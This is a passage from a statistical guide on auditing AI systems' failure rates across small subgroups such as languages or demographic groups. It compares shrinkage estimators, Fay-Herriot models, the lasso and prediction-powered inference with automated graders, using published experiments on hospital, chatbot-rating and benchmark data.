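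For weighted samples, the auditor multiplies the weighted failure rate by the effective sample size to get an effective number of failures. If 20 flagged and 20 unflagged conversations are as informative as a random sample of 44, a weighted rate of 12% becomes 5.3 failures in 44. Some software calculates the effective sample size as y(1 − y)/D̂, where a survey formula gives the sampling variance D̂, but this is zero divided by zero when the sample has no failures. The auditor should instead calculate the effective sample size from a design effect estimated on all languages together.

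Dong and colleagues model the clusters directly. Each cluster's count follows a beta-binomial distribution, which allows people in the same cluster to have similar outcomes, and the clusters' average rates follow a logit-normal model with a shared term for each area. They recommend this kind of model when data are too sparse for reliable direct estimates, because it can handle counts of zero. In the Kenyan survey, it pulled the estimates for small areas towards the regional average more strongly than their Fay-Herriot model did. They warn that the assumed distribution of individual outcomes is hard to check.

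This model doesn't use sampling weights either, so it has to represent the sampling plan in some other way. The Kenyan survey had sampled too many urban clusters, where antenatal care was more common, and models that ignored this gave higher estimates. Dong and colleagues added a term for rural clusters, then combined the urban and rural rates according to each area's population. An auditor who checks extra flagged conversations can do the same. She includes a term for flagged cases and, if 10% of a language's conversations are flagged, calculates

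θ = 0.1 × (rate for flagged cases) + 0.9 × (rate for the rest).

### Matching the remedy to the problem

An auditor with counts from simple random samples can calculate D from the regression estimate if she mainly wants the rates. If she also wants good intervals, she can use a binomial model. Smoothing is more useful when she has only published variances from complicated samples. None of these methods corrects mistakes by the graders, which bias the counts. The last column gives each method's estimate for 0 failures in 40, where using the raw variance gives 0%.

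| Remedy | What it repairs | What remains | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled variance, σ²/n | Zero and noisy variances | Wrong when failure rates differ | 6.6% |
| Variance from the regression estimate, r(1 − r)/n | Zero and noisy variances, and differences in rates that the covariates predict | Wrong for subgroups that the regression predicts badly | 6.6% |
| Smoothing log D̂ on log n | Noisy variances, including those from complicated samples | Zeros need separate treatment, and logarithms add bias | 6.4% |
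| Phantom data | Zero variances | Other variances stay noisy, and the result depends on the scale | 2.8% or 7.6% |
| Joint model of rates and variances (shared scale) | Uncertainty about D for normal outcomes | Counts rare failures twice and trusts D̂ too much | About 1.5% |
| Arcsine transform | Dependence of D on the failure rate, and zero variances | Biased when failures are few | 5.5%, or 6.3% with Anscombe's correction |
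| Beta-binomial model | Zero variances, and the normal approximation for sampling error | Assumes independent cases and a Beta distribution of rates | 6.6% |
| Logit-normal binomial model | Zero variances, and the normal approximation for sampling error | Assumes independent cases and a bell curve for log odds | About 6.8% |
| Beta-binomial model with effective sample size | Also repeated users and unequal weights | Needs a design effect from other data | 7.4% with a design effect of 2.5 |

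## Tests of shrinkage on a model's error rates by race, age and gender

Researchers can test shrinkage on a real AI system if they have far more graded cases than an audit would. They treat the rates in the full data as the truth, draw a sample the size of an audit, and see which method's estimates come closest to them. Herlihy and colleagues ran an early test on the diabetes records, which show which patients returned to the hospital within 30 days, so nobody had to grade the model's predictions. Later work, such as that of Kawano and colleagues, studies systems whose outputs do need grading, and supplements a small set of human labels with automated grades.

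### The diabetes experiment

The records cover hospital stays of one to fourteen days between 1998 and 2008. Herlihy and colleagues used a quarter of them to train the readmission model, a logistic regression, and set its threshold so that it would refer 20% of patients for extra care. The other 73,988 admissions, of 55,157 people, were the ground truth. From these they drew 20 samples of 5,000 and estimated six measures for each of the 32 subgroups:

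- selection rate, the share of patients the model refers
- accuracy, the share of patients it classifies correctly
- false negative rate, the share of returning patients it fails to refer
- false positive rate, the share of other patients it refers
- precision, the share of referred patients who return
- AUC, the chance that a returning patient has a higher risk score than one who doesn't return

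For Hispanic women over 80, the "true" rate comes from the model's results on roughly 90 admissions. The experiment therefore shows how well each method estimates the rates in a fixed set of records, which may differ from the rates for future patients.

### Four alternatives to the direct estimate

The first three alternatives need sampling variances, and all of them used the pooled variance, σ²/n. The James-Stein version pulls every subgroup the same fraction of the way towards the overall average, ȳ. That fraction is

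(m − 3)σ² / Σ n(y − ȳ)²,

with a maximum of 1. A subgroup of 1,000 patients therefore moves as large a fraction of the way as a subgroup of six.

The empirical Bayes version corrects this by giving each subgroup its own weight, A/(A + D). It is a Fay-Herriot model whose only covariate is a constant, like the six-language audit. The estimate of A is

[Σ n(y − ȳ)² − (m − 1)σ²] / (N − Σ n²/N),

or zero if that is negative, where N is the total number of cases. Because it has no covariates, the experiment doesn't test the part of the Fay-Herriot model that predicts different rates for different subgroups.

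The third method, which Herlihy and colleagues propose, is a penalized regression called the lasso. It minimizes

Σ (y − prediction)²/D + λ Σ |coefficient|,

where the penalty λ discourages large coefficients. The inputs are an indicator for each of the 32 subgroups, ten indicators for single traits such as "Hispanic", and seven facts about the subgroup's patients, such as their average number of earlier hospital stays. With λ = 0, the subgroup indicators reproduce the direct estimates exactly. With a very large λ, every subgroup gets the same average. To choose λ, the researchers repeatedly fitted the regression to nine-tenths of the sample and tested it on the rest.

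The seven facts come from the same sample as the direct estimates, which is a weakness because errors in the facts may be correlated with errors in y.

The lasso treats unusual subgroups differently from a Fay-Herriot model. Suppose a subgroup's direct estimate is g above the overall average, and ignore all inputs except its own indicator. The lasso chooses the b that minimizes (b − g)²/D + λ|b|. The solution moves g towards zero by a fixed amount, λD/2, and stops if it reaches zero. If the penalty were λb² instead, the solution would be

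b = g × (1/λ) / (1/λ + D),

which is the Fay-Herriot weight with A = 1/λ. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, work out this connection for the general case with several traits. The table applies both rules to a language with 40 checked cases in the invented audit, with λ set so that they agree at 6 failures.

| Failures in 40 cases | Direct estimate | Fay-Herriot estimate | Lasso estimate |
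|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 5% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 6 | 15% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 12 | 30% | 11.9% | 24.3% |
| 20 | 50% | 15.5% | 44.3% |

The lasso sets small gaps to zero and keeps most of a large one, which suits an audit meant to find a few badly served groups. In tiny samples, however, it can remove large gaps too. With six cases instead of 40, the same λ would set any gap smaller than 38 percentage points to zero.

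In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) model the risk scores that the AI system gives to individual patients, rather than each subgroup's error rate. (This is not the Miller who recommends clustered standard errors.) In a simple version, the scores follow a normal distribution whose mean depends on the patient's traits, medical history and actual outcome. They fit this model to the whole sample, simulate many scores for each subgroup, and calculate the error rates from the simulated scores.

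This method uses information that the direct estimate ignores, such as whether a score was just below the threshold or far below it. It also needs only one fitted model for all the measures, while the lasso needs a separate regression for each. But the results depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. If the true scores followed an exponential distribution, 5.0% of them would be more than two standard deviations above the mean, while a normal model would predict 2.3%, and more data wouldn't close that gap. Miller and colleagues recommend comparing the model with a smoothed histogram of each subgroup's scores, and using the direct estimate if the histogram predicts new scores better. The method can't evaluate systems that don't produce scores, such as speech recognizers.

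### Which estimates came closest

The James-Stein, empirical Bayes and lasso estimates were about equally accurate, and clearly more accurate than the direct estimates and the score model. The improvement was greatest in subgroups of 25 or fewer patients, where the lasso tended to do best. Empirical Bayes was slightly better in larger subgroups.

This is good evidence for shrinkage on these data, but the gain depends on how similar the subgroups are. If A and the average are known, shrinkage reduces the typical error by 55% when the standard deviation of the true rates is half the standard error of the direct estimates, but by only 11% when it is twice the standard error. That may be why the model without covariates helped so little in Kawano and colleagues' study, where the subgroups were task types as different as mathematics and following instructions.

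Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) tested shrinkage with covariates in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*. They estimated the accuracy of four small language models on different topics by combining each direct estimate with a prediction from boosted decision trees. Their method becomes the Fay-Herriot model when a linear regression replaces the trees. The table gives the mean squared error as a fraction of the direct estimate's, using the median across several sets of multiple-choice questions.

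| Questions per subgroup | Regression alone | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

The combined estimate still helped at 50 questions, where the regression alone was much worse than the direct estimate. But the gains are modest, because a relative mean squared error of 0.81 means a typical error only 10% smaller. The gains might have been larger if Fogliato and colleagues had used better sampling variances than those from the plug-in formula y(1 − y)/n. On one set of text-generation tasks, combining the estimates raised the typical error from about 3.2 percentage points to 4.0. When Fogliato and colleagues also used a lasso for their own regression, their method performed similarly to that of Herlihy and colleagues.

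The ranking of the methods isn't settled, even for the diabetes records. Khodak and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original experiment, used the records to evaluate a model that predicts how a hospital stay ends. Their method replaces the single variance A with separate variances for race, sex, age and their combinations, so each subgroup's estimate draws more on subgroups that share an influential trait. On these records, the method was significantly more accurate than the lasso and James-Stein, especially for small subgroups. On speech recordings, it was about as accurate as James-Stein.

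They also tested borrowing from other organizations' evaluations. They trained an income classifier on Californian data, then estimated its error rates by race, sex and age in the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. Using subgroup averages from all 50 places roughly halved the estimates' average error in a typical place, compared with direct estimates, and reduced it in 48 places. The method needs only the averages, the case counts and a shared variance, so hospitals that use the same model could pool their audits without exchanging patient records.

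### Intervals

Lasso estimates are biased, so an interval based only on their variance would be too narrow. Herlihy and colleagues selected inputs with the lasso, refit the regression with a penalty on only the inputs the lasso hadn't selected, and repeated both steps on simulated data. Averaged over the subgroups, the resulting intervals contained the true values about as often as they should, and they were up to 20% narrower than the direct intervals. The score model's intervals were narrower still, but they missed the true values far too often.

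Miller and colleagues had found similar problems when they used the diabetes records to test predictions of readmission at any time. The table shows how often their 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value.

| Method | AUC | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 95% | 58% | 53% |
| Score model with traits and outcome | 22% | 18% | 54% |
| Score model with medical history added | 87% | 53% | 72% |
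| Score model with combinations of traits added | 89% | 52% | 71% |

Leaving out medical history made the intervals for AUC almost useless. The direct intervals also did badly for the false positive rate, probably because the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width when a small subgroup has no false positives.

Herlihy and colleagues gave no intervals for empirical Bayes because they knew of no standard procedure. Statisticians have several procedures for the Fay-Herriot model, but the experiment did not test them. Fogliato and colleagues tested the robust intervals of Armstrong and colleagues, which were about 20% narrower than the direct intervals and had average coverage of at least 90% in most of the tests.

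### Tests for differences between subgroups

An auditor may also want to know whether the subgroups differ at all. Herlihy and colleagues compared pairs of ordinary regressions, one of which had extra inputs, using the statistic

F = [(R₀ − R₁)/k] / [R₁/(m − p)].

R₀ and R₁ are the weighted sums of squared residuals from the smaller and larger regressions, k is the number of added coefficients, and p is the total number of coefficients in the larger regression. The regressions left out the 32 subgroup indicators, which would have fitted the direct estimates perfectly and made R₁ zero. A small p-value means that such a large improvement in fit would be unlikely if the added inputs were unrelated to the measure.

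| Measure | Patient facts added to a constant | Race, age and gender added to a constant | Race, age and gender added to patient facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Accuracy | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.005 |
| False positive rate | 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| False negative rate | 0.093 | 0.473 | 0.735 |
| Precision | 0.316 | 0.493 | 0.470 |
| AUC | 0.281 | 0.438 | 0.726 |

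The first three measures differ by race, age or gender in ways that the patient facts don't explain. The tests detected no differences in the false negative rate, but Herlihy and colleagues warn against reading this as equal performance. The intervals were very wide because only returning patients count towards this rate. For example, if 10% of patients return, a subgroup of 620 has only about 62 who count. If the model misses 55% of them in one such subgroup and 65% in another, a standard test would detect the gap only about a fifth of the time. Most of the 32 subgroups have far fewer than 620 patients.

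Shrinkage makes the estimated error rates of different groups more similar, which a reader could mistake for evidence of fairness. Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage biases their own estimates towards less disparity, and urge readers to look at the intervals too.

A low p-value can also mislead. Herlihy and colleagues tried the tests on artificial outcomes with a known cause. The test for a combination of age and race correctly gave a low p-value (p = 0.002) when the rate depended on a particular combination of the two. But it also gave p < 0.001 when the rate depended only on the patients' number of diagnoses.

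### What happens when the variances are wrong

Herlihy and colleagues argue that their method is consistent even when the sampling variances are badly wrong, so its estimates still converge to the true rates as every subgroup grows. Their regression uses the variances only as weights, so errors in them make the estimates less precise but don't change the values they converge to.

The convergence argument holds for the regression because its subgroup indicators let it fit any set of rates. As the sampling variances D shrink, the squared gaps between fitted and observed rates outweigh the penalty, as long as λ doesn't grow too quickly. This is true even if every D is wrong by the same factor. A Fay-Herriot estimate also converges, unless the estimate of the model variance A is zero. But its reported error is also calculated from D, so an error in D still distorts that figure even when the estimate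 converges.

Suppose one language in the invented audit has a design effect of 4 because some users appear more than once, and the auditor ignores this. She uses the correct A but calculates D as 0.0736/n, a quarter of its true value. Errors are in percentage points.

| Checked cases | Actual typical error | Reported typical error | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 89% |
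| 400 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 68% |

The estimate improves as the sample grows, but coverage gets worse because the estimate gives more weight to data whose precision the auditor has overstated. Coverage is better with the small sample only because the correct A keeps most of the weight on the regression.

If she ignores the same design effect in every language, her estimate of A will also be wrong. With 40 cases per language and enough languages to measure the scatter precisely, she would report a typical error of 3.7 points when it is actually 6.6, and her 95% intervals would contain the true rate about 74% of the time. Adding more languages of the same size wouldn't help, because consistency depends on the number of cases per language.

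## Adding automated grades to a small set of human labels

Somebody has to read a chatbot's answer to find out whether it failed, and an auditor may be able to afford only 40 human labels per language. Automated grades are far cheaper. Kawano and colleagues used gpt-5-nano, a small language model, to grade all 68,371 responses in the PRISM dataset for about six dollars. Uncorrected automated grades give biased failure rates, but the auditor can use her few human labels to estimate the bias and remove it.

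### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. Survey statisticians already knew the formula as the difference estimator. Let f be the automated grade of a case, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Write f̄ for the average grade over all of the subgroup's cases, and f̄ₛ for the average over the cases that also have human labels. With y as the failure rate in the human labels, the estimate is

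f̄ + (y − f̄ₛ).

The first term is the automated failure rate, and the bracket is the average gap between human and automated grades in the labeled sample.

Suppose one language in the invented audit has 10,000 conversations, and the grader flags 10% of them as failures. Humans label a random 40 and find 6 failures, or 15%. The grader flagged five of those six, plus two conversations that the humans passed, so it flagged 7 of the 40, or 17.5%. The estimate is

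10% + (15% − 17.5%) = 7.5%.

This is half the rate in the human labels. The grader flagged 17.5% of the sample but only 10% of all conversations, so failures are probably overrepresented in the sample, and the formula corrects for that.

Write h for the human label of a case. If the subgroup has many more graded cases than labeled ones, f̄ is almost exact, and the sampling variance is

D = Var(h − f) / n.

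The difference h − f between the human label and the automated grade is zero whenever the two agree, so its variance is roughly the share of cases on which they disagree. The variance of the human labels alone is roughly the failure rate. The correction therefore helps only if disagreements are rarer than failures. When failures are rare, even a fairly accurate grader may disagree with the human too often for the correction to help.

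To protect against a poor grader, the auditor can apply only part of the correction:

t = y + λ(f̄ − f̄ₛ).

With λ = 0 this is the human failure rate, and with λ = 1 it is the estimate above. (This λ has nothing to do with the lasso's penalty.) The value that minimizes the variance is

λ = Cov(h, f) / Var(f),

and the variance is then

D = (1 − c²) θ(1 − θ) / n,

where c is the correlation between human labels and automated grades. A grader whose grades are unrelated to the human labels gets λ = 0 and does no harm. The next table gives typical errors in percentage points for 40 human labels.

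| True failure rate | Grader's sensitivity | Grader's specificity | Best λ | Labels alone | Full correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 95% | 99% | 0.89 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 8% | 90% | 97% | 0.71 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 8% | 50% | 90% | 0.26 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| 1% | 90% | 97% | 0.23 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

With the grader in the second row, 40 labels are as informative as about 106 without it. In the last row, the failure rate is 1% and most of the same grader's flags are false alarms, so applying the full correction nearly doubles the error. Tuning prevents this increase, but the grader then helps only a little.

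### Why a few labels still leave a noisy estimate

The tuned estimate is still a direct estimate. The correction uses only the subgroup's own labels, so halving the error still takes four times as many labels, no matter how many automated grades the auditor collects.

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, point out a related limit. An unbiased estimate can't take full advantage of a grader that is right on average but wrong about individual cases. Suppose the grader misses failures in 2% of all cases and raises false alarms in another 2%. The mistakes cancel, so the average automated grade equals the true failure rate. An auditor who doesn't know this and applies the full correction using 40 labels adds a typical error of 3.2 percentage points to a figure that was already right.

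A good grader also brings back the problem of zero variance estimates. If the human and the grader agree on every item in a sample, the usual estimate of Var(h − f) is zero. In samples of 40, this happens 23% of the time with the second row's grader and 59% of the time with the first row's better grader. With human labels alone, the estimated variance is zero in only 4% of samples. As with ordinary sampling variances, the auditor can avoid this problem by estimating the disagreement rate from all languages together.

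### Automated grades in a Fay-Herriot model

Kawano and colleagues (September 2026) replace y with the tuned estimate t in the Fay-Herriot model and call this method prediction-powered smoothing. The method can use the automated grades twice. The grades on individual cases reduce D through the tuned correction, and each subgroup's average grade can serve as a covariate in x, which reduces A if it tracks the differences between subgroups.

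In the invented audit, the tuned correction with λ = 0.71 gives 9.6% for the language with 6 failures in 40. D falls from 0.00184 to 0.0007, the weight γ rises from 0.18 to 0.36, and the Fay-Herriot estimate is 8.6%. Its typical error falls only from 1.8 points to 1.6, because most of the estimate's accuracy already came from the regression. If using the average grade as a covariate also cuts A from 0.0004 to 0.0001, the typical error falls to 0.9 points. The covariate alone, without the tuned correction, would reduce it to 1.0.

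The two datasets that Kawano and colleagues studied show much the same pattern. Both have a known outcome for every case, so the researchers could draw 100 samples, each containing 10% of the cases, and compare each estimate with the truth. The first dataset is the benchmark described earlier, with 9,324 questions in 34 task types, and the aim is to estimate phi-4's accuracy on each type. The questions have known answers, so the benchmark needs no grader, and earlier models' results on the same questions take the place of automated grades. The table gives typical errors in percentage points for three choices of earlier results.

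| Estimate | Mathematics model | Small general model | Share of earlier models correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4's sampled answers alone | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Full correction | 10.6 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| Tuned correction | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| Fay-Herriot on sampled answers | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Fay-Herriot on tuned correction | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| The same, with effects for the five benchmarks | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

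With either model alone, the full correction was worse than no correction, and tuning reduced λ to about a third. Kawano and colleagues estimate one λ from all task types together because this gives a steadier value than estimating λ separately for each small subgroup.

Most of the improvement in the Fay-Herriot rows came from the covariate. With the share of earlier models as the extra information, shrinking the tuned estimates towards a common average lowered the typical error from 7.4 points to 7.2, and adding the covariate lowered it to 6.1. The best estimate's advantage over the sampled answers alone shrank as samples grew. Its error was 27% lower when 10% of the questions were sampled and 18% lower when 30% were.

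The model in the last row groups the 34 task types by the five larger benchmarks they come from. It splits u into one part shared by all task types in a benchmark and one part specific to each type. If phi-4 does worse than the regression predicts on most mathematics task types, the estimates for the other mathematics types move too. In an audit, the larger groups could be language families, so a surprisingly high failure rate in Lithuanian would raise the estimate for Latvian. The auditor would have to estimate the variance between families from very few families. Kawano and colleagues had only five benchmarks and used a mildly informative prior to keep the estimates stable.

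### User ratings of chatbot responses

The second dataset, PRISM, is closer to an audit of a deployed system. Its 1,500 participants talked to 21 language models and rated each response from 1 to 100. Kawano and colleagues treated the ratings as the human labels and estimated average satisfaction for 63 subgroups, one for each model in each of three conversation types. A 10% sample gives about 108 ratings per subgroup.

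gpt-5-nano read each conversation and predicted the participant's rating. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.40 with the ratings of individual responses, but their subgroup averages had a correlation of 0.93 with the true averages. Such a grader is much more useful as a covariate than for correcting direct estimates. Some estimates in the next table also use "response facts", which are the response's length, whether it answered the opening prompt, and whether the participant chose it over the alternatives on the screen. The table gives errors and widths in points on the rating scale.

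| Estimate | Typical error | Average width of 95% interval (one sample) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings alone | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Tuned correction, automated grades | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| Tuned correction, grades and response facts | 2.1 | 8.9 |
| Fay-Herriot, grades | 2.3 | 9.0 |
| Fay-Herriot, grades and response facts | 1.5 | 5.6 |
| Fay-Herriot with model effects, grades | 1.9 | 8.6 |
| Fay-Herriot with model effects, grades and response facts | 1.7 | 7.6 |

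Adding response facts, which include whether the participant chose the response, made the largest difference, but an auditor may not be able to do the same. Participants gave an average of 82 to the responses they chose and 54 to the rest, so the record of their choices is close to a second rating. The automated grades differed by only about five points between chosen and rejected responses. Most deployed chatbots show one answer at a time, so their logs don't contain these choices.

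Smoothing narrowed the intervals most for subgroups with the least data. In the quarter of subgroups with the least precise ratings, intervals averaged 15 points wide with ratings alone, 12 with the best tuned correction and 7 with the best Fay-Herriot estimate. An auditor would most want the extra precision in these subgroups because they also had the lowest satisfaction.

Averaged over subgroups, the 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time on the benchmark and 94% to 96% of the time on PRISM. This coverage is good, especially since Kawano and colleagues calculated D from each subgroup's own sample and treated it as known. But neither dataset tested the method on rare failures in tiny samples. The smallest task type had 146 questions, so a 10% sample contained about 15, and the smallest PRISM subgroup supplied about 42 ratings. PRISM's 100-point ratings also almost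 never produce a variance of zero.

The benchmark scored each answer as right or wrong. Kawano and colleagues dropped one task type that phi-4 answered perfectly. In the 10% samples, an average of 0.6 of the other 34 task types per sample had answers that were all right or all wrong, and Kawano and colleagues left those types out of that sample's results. An auditor of rare failures would have far too many such subgroups to leave them out.

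The intervals also describe a fixed set of conversations. PRISM contains about 46 ratings per participant, so an auditor predicting satisfaction among next month's users would have to allow for clustering by participant.

The human labels still need to come from a random sample when automated grades are added. If they come only from conversations that somebody complained about, the gap between human and automated grades may differ from the gap in other conversations, which would bias the correction.

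### Choosing a model without knowing the truth

Including the effects for the 21 language models improved the PRISM estimates when the auditor had only automated grades, but made them worse when she also had response facts. An auditor can't directly check whether the version with or without these effects is closer to the truth, so Kawano and colleagues developed a way to estimate each version's error from the labels alone.

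They start with cross-validation. They split each subgroup's labels at random into five parts, fit the model to four, and compare its estimate with the average of the fifth. They do this for each part in turn and average the squared gaps. This average overstates the model's error because the average of each held-out part is itself noisy. It is also slightly off because a held-out part with unusually many failures leaves unusually few for the other four. They estimate both effects from the differences between the five parts and remove them.

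A subtler problem remains. If the whole sample happens to contain too many failures, all five parts tend to have too many, and an estimate that stays close to the sample looks better than it is. For a Fay-Herriot estimate based on the human labels alone, the correction for this is approximately

(2γ − 1)D.

The correction adds D to the score when γ = 1, where the estimate is just the direct estimate, and subtracts D when γ = 0, where the estimate does not use the subgroup's own labels.

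In one PRISM sample, the corrected scores ranked all seven estimates in the table in the right order. The next table compares four ways of choosing among these estimates over 100 samples, with the same total number of labels.

| Method | Typical error of the chosen estimate | Reported error divided by actual error |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected cross-validation | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 1.53 | 4.00 |
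| Half of the labels held out | 1.56 | 2.59 |
| A fifth of the labels held out | 1.68 | 3.54 |

Ordinary cross-validation picked equally good estimates, so the corrections aren't necessary for choosing a model here. They matter if the auditor wants to know the size of the error, though a single corrected score can still be well off. In the sample that Kawano and colleagues present in detail, the winning estimate had a score of 1.1 points, compared with a typical error of 1.5 over all 100 samples.

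The correction also depends on D, and in small audits it can be larger in magnitude than the error it is used to estimate. With 40 labels in the invented audit, (2γ − 1)D is −0.0012, while the mean squared error of the Fay-Herriot estimate is 0.0003. As with data thinning, a language with no failures is a problem because its raw estimate of 0% gets a perfect score. This flaw couldn't show up in PRISM's ratings, so the method needs testing on rare failures before an auditor relies on it to choose between raw and smoothed rates.

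### Shrinkage towards the average automated grade

Li and Ignatiadis also shrink the tuned estimate, but they use the subgroup's average automated grade as the target, without fitting a regression:

γt + (1 − γ)f̄, with γ = A / (A + D).

A now stands for the average squared gap between f̄ and the true rate. If there are many more grades than labels, they choose the A that minimizes the sum over subgroups of

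(1 − γ)²(t − f̄)² + (2γ − 1)D.

Each term is an unbiased estimate of the combined estimate's squared error in that subgroup. Its first part grows as the tuned estimate t and the automated average f̄ differ more, and its second part is the same correction as in the cross-validation score. None of this requires normal distributions. Li and Ignatiadis prove that, as the number of subgroups grows, the combined estimate's average squared error becomes no larger than that of either t or f̄.

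The first test of the method used the 200 products with the most reviews in a set of Amazon food reviews. It estimated each product's average star rating with only 20% of the product's ratings visible. BERT, a language model, predicted ratings from the review text, either without fine-tuning or after fine-tuning on reviews of other products. A second test estimated the share of spiral galaxies in 122 groups, using galaxy images that volunteers had classified. The table gives mean squared errors in thousandths.

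| Estimate | Amazon, no fine-tuning | Amazon, fine-tuned | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 24.3 | 24.3 | 2.07 |
| Average automated grade | 41.3 | 3.9 | 7.20 |
| Tuned correction | 10.6 | 6.3 | 1.03 |
| Tuned correction, shrunk towards the average of all groups | 9.3 | 6.3 | 0.98 |
| Tuned correction, shrunk towards the average automated grade | 8.5 | 3.3 | 0.89 |

Without fine-tuning, the automated averages were less accurate than the labels alone, but shrinking estimates toward them still helped. The typical error fell from 0.16 stars with labels alone to 0.10 with the tuned correction and 0.09 with shrinkage. With the fine-tuned model, shrinkage nearly halved the squared error of the tuned correction.

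Individual products benefited less evenly. Without fine-tuning, the final estimates were closer to the truth than estimates from the labels alone for 71% of products, compared with 70% for the tuned correction alone. For galaxies, shrinkage lowered the average error, but the share of groups that improved fell from 68% to 67%.

The theory treats the variances and covariances behind D as known. In the experiments on real data, Li and Ignatiadis estimated them from each group's sample, and the published version extends the method to unknown variances. They chose the Amazon products with the most reviews so that large differences in precision wouldn't favor shrinkage, and each product had at least about 40 labels. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out the very small groups that concern an auditor. Li and Ignatiadis also give no intervals.

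Without a regression, the method can't remove a bias that all subgroups share. In the invented audit, a grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity records a failure rate of about 10% when the true rate is 8%, and it errs by nearly the same amount in every language. Shrinking towards f̄ then pulls every estimate towards a figure two points too high. A Fay-Herriot model with f̄ as a covariate estimates the relationship between recorded and true rates, and can remove almost all of the bias if the grader is equally accurate in every language. Estimating β adds some error.

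### Recalibration across subgroups

In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) use other subgroups' labels to improve the automated grades, whereas shrinkage uses them to change the estimate directly. They then correct the estimate using only the subgroup's own labels, so it stays approximately unbiased even if the grader behaves differently in that subgroup.

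The simplest version of this idea, shifting every score by a constant, doesn't change the correction. Suppose the auditor finds that the grader's scores average five points too high in the other languages, and subtracts five points from every Latvian score. Both f̄ and f̄ₛ fall by five points, so the correction stays the same. Multiplying every score by a constant doesn't help either, because the best λ changes to compensate. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that recalibration can improve on a tuned correction only if the relationship between automated scores and human labels is curved.

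For example, suppose the grader gives each conversation a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and labels from other languages show this pattern:

| Automated score | Share of conversations | Share that humans judge to be failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 12% |
| 1 | 5% | 92% |

A score of 0.5 looks like an even chance of failure, but only 12% of items with that score fail. Recalibrating the scores, by replacing each one with the failure rate in the last column, reduces the typical error of the tuned estimate for 40 labels from 3.4 points to 3.0, compared with 4.3 for labels alone. Recalibration can't help if the grader gives only yes-or-no verdicts, because these take only two values and a straight line always fits two points. An auditor who wants to recalibrate therefore needs to save the grader's scores as well as its verdicts.

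For each task, Emmenegger and colleagues fit the relationship to the labels from all the other tasks using isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down as the score rises. A second version mixes in a curve fit to the task's own labels. This protects against errors when the grader behaves differently on that task, but the method needs more labels to work well.

Their case study tests whether language models answered questions about the 2024 US election differently when users stated their race or party. It covers 72 tasks, with 24 pairs of prompts for each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Each task has 186 pairs of answers. People rated how similar in meaning 40 of those pairs were, with five ratings per pair, for a total of 14,400 ratings from 5,760 people. GPT-5 mini graded all the pairs. Recalibration narrowed the intervals, but nobody knows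 the true averages for the human data, so the study can't show whether the intervals contain them as often as they should.

To check that, Emmenegger and colleagues used GPT-5 mini's scores as the truth and GPT-4o mini as the grader. Recalibration with the other tasks' labels gave the smallest errors and the narrowest intervals. But with few labels, every method's intervals missed the truth too often because of how the tuning factor, λ, was chosen. Choosing λ to make the gaps small in 40 labeled cases also makes them look smaller than they are in the rest. Setting λ to 1 improved coverage and hardly changed the errors, because the recalibrated scores needed little further tuning. The researchers therefore used λ = 1 for the human data.

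Auditing yes-or-no failures would be harder, because human labels and automated verdicts can agree on all 40 cases, and the guarantee for each task holds only in large samples.

*FAB-PPI* (Cortinovis and Caron, 2025) falls between shrinkage and a purely direct estimate. It adds a prior on the quality of the automated predictions, which improves the results when the observed quality is plausible under that prior. When it isn't, the method falls back on ordinary prediction-powered inference, provided the prior is a suitable one. The coverage guarantee holds in both cases, much like that of Burris and Hoff's intervals, but the method handles one estimate at a time and doesn't estimate its prior from the other subgroups.

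### Accuracy on average and in a badly served language

The next table compares the methods in the invented audit. Each language has 40 human labels and thousands of yes-or-no automated grades, and the average true failure rate is 8%. In most languages, the grader's sensitivity is about 90% and its specificity about 97%. Both vary slightly between these languages, which leaves A at 0.0001 after a regression on the average grade. In one language, the system fails 20% of the time and the grader catches only half of the failures. The figures assume that the auditor knows λ, β and A and uses the D of an ordinary language throughout. Errors are in percentage points.

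| Method | Typical error, ordinary language | Average estimate, badly served language | Typical error, badly served language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 4.3 | 20.0% | 6.3 |
| Tuned correction | 2.6 | 20.0% | 5.2 |
| Shrinkage towards the average automated grade | 1.7 | 15.5% | 5.0 |
| Fay-Herriot, with the average grade as covariate | 0.9 | 12.0% | 8.1 |

Recalibration would leave the second row unchanged because the grades are yes-or-no verdicts. If the grades were scores, recalibration could lower the errors while keeping the average at 20%. But it would not give the accuracy in ordinary languages that only shrinkage can provide.

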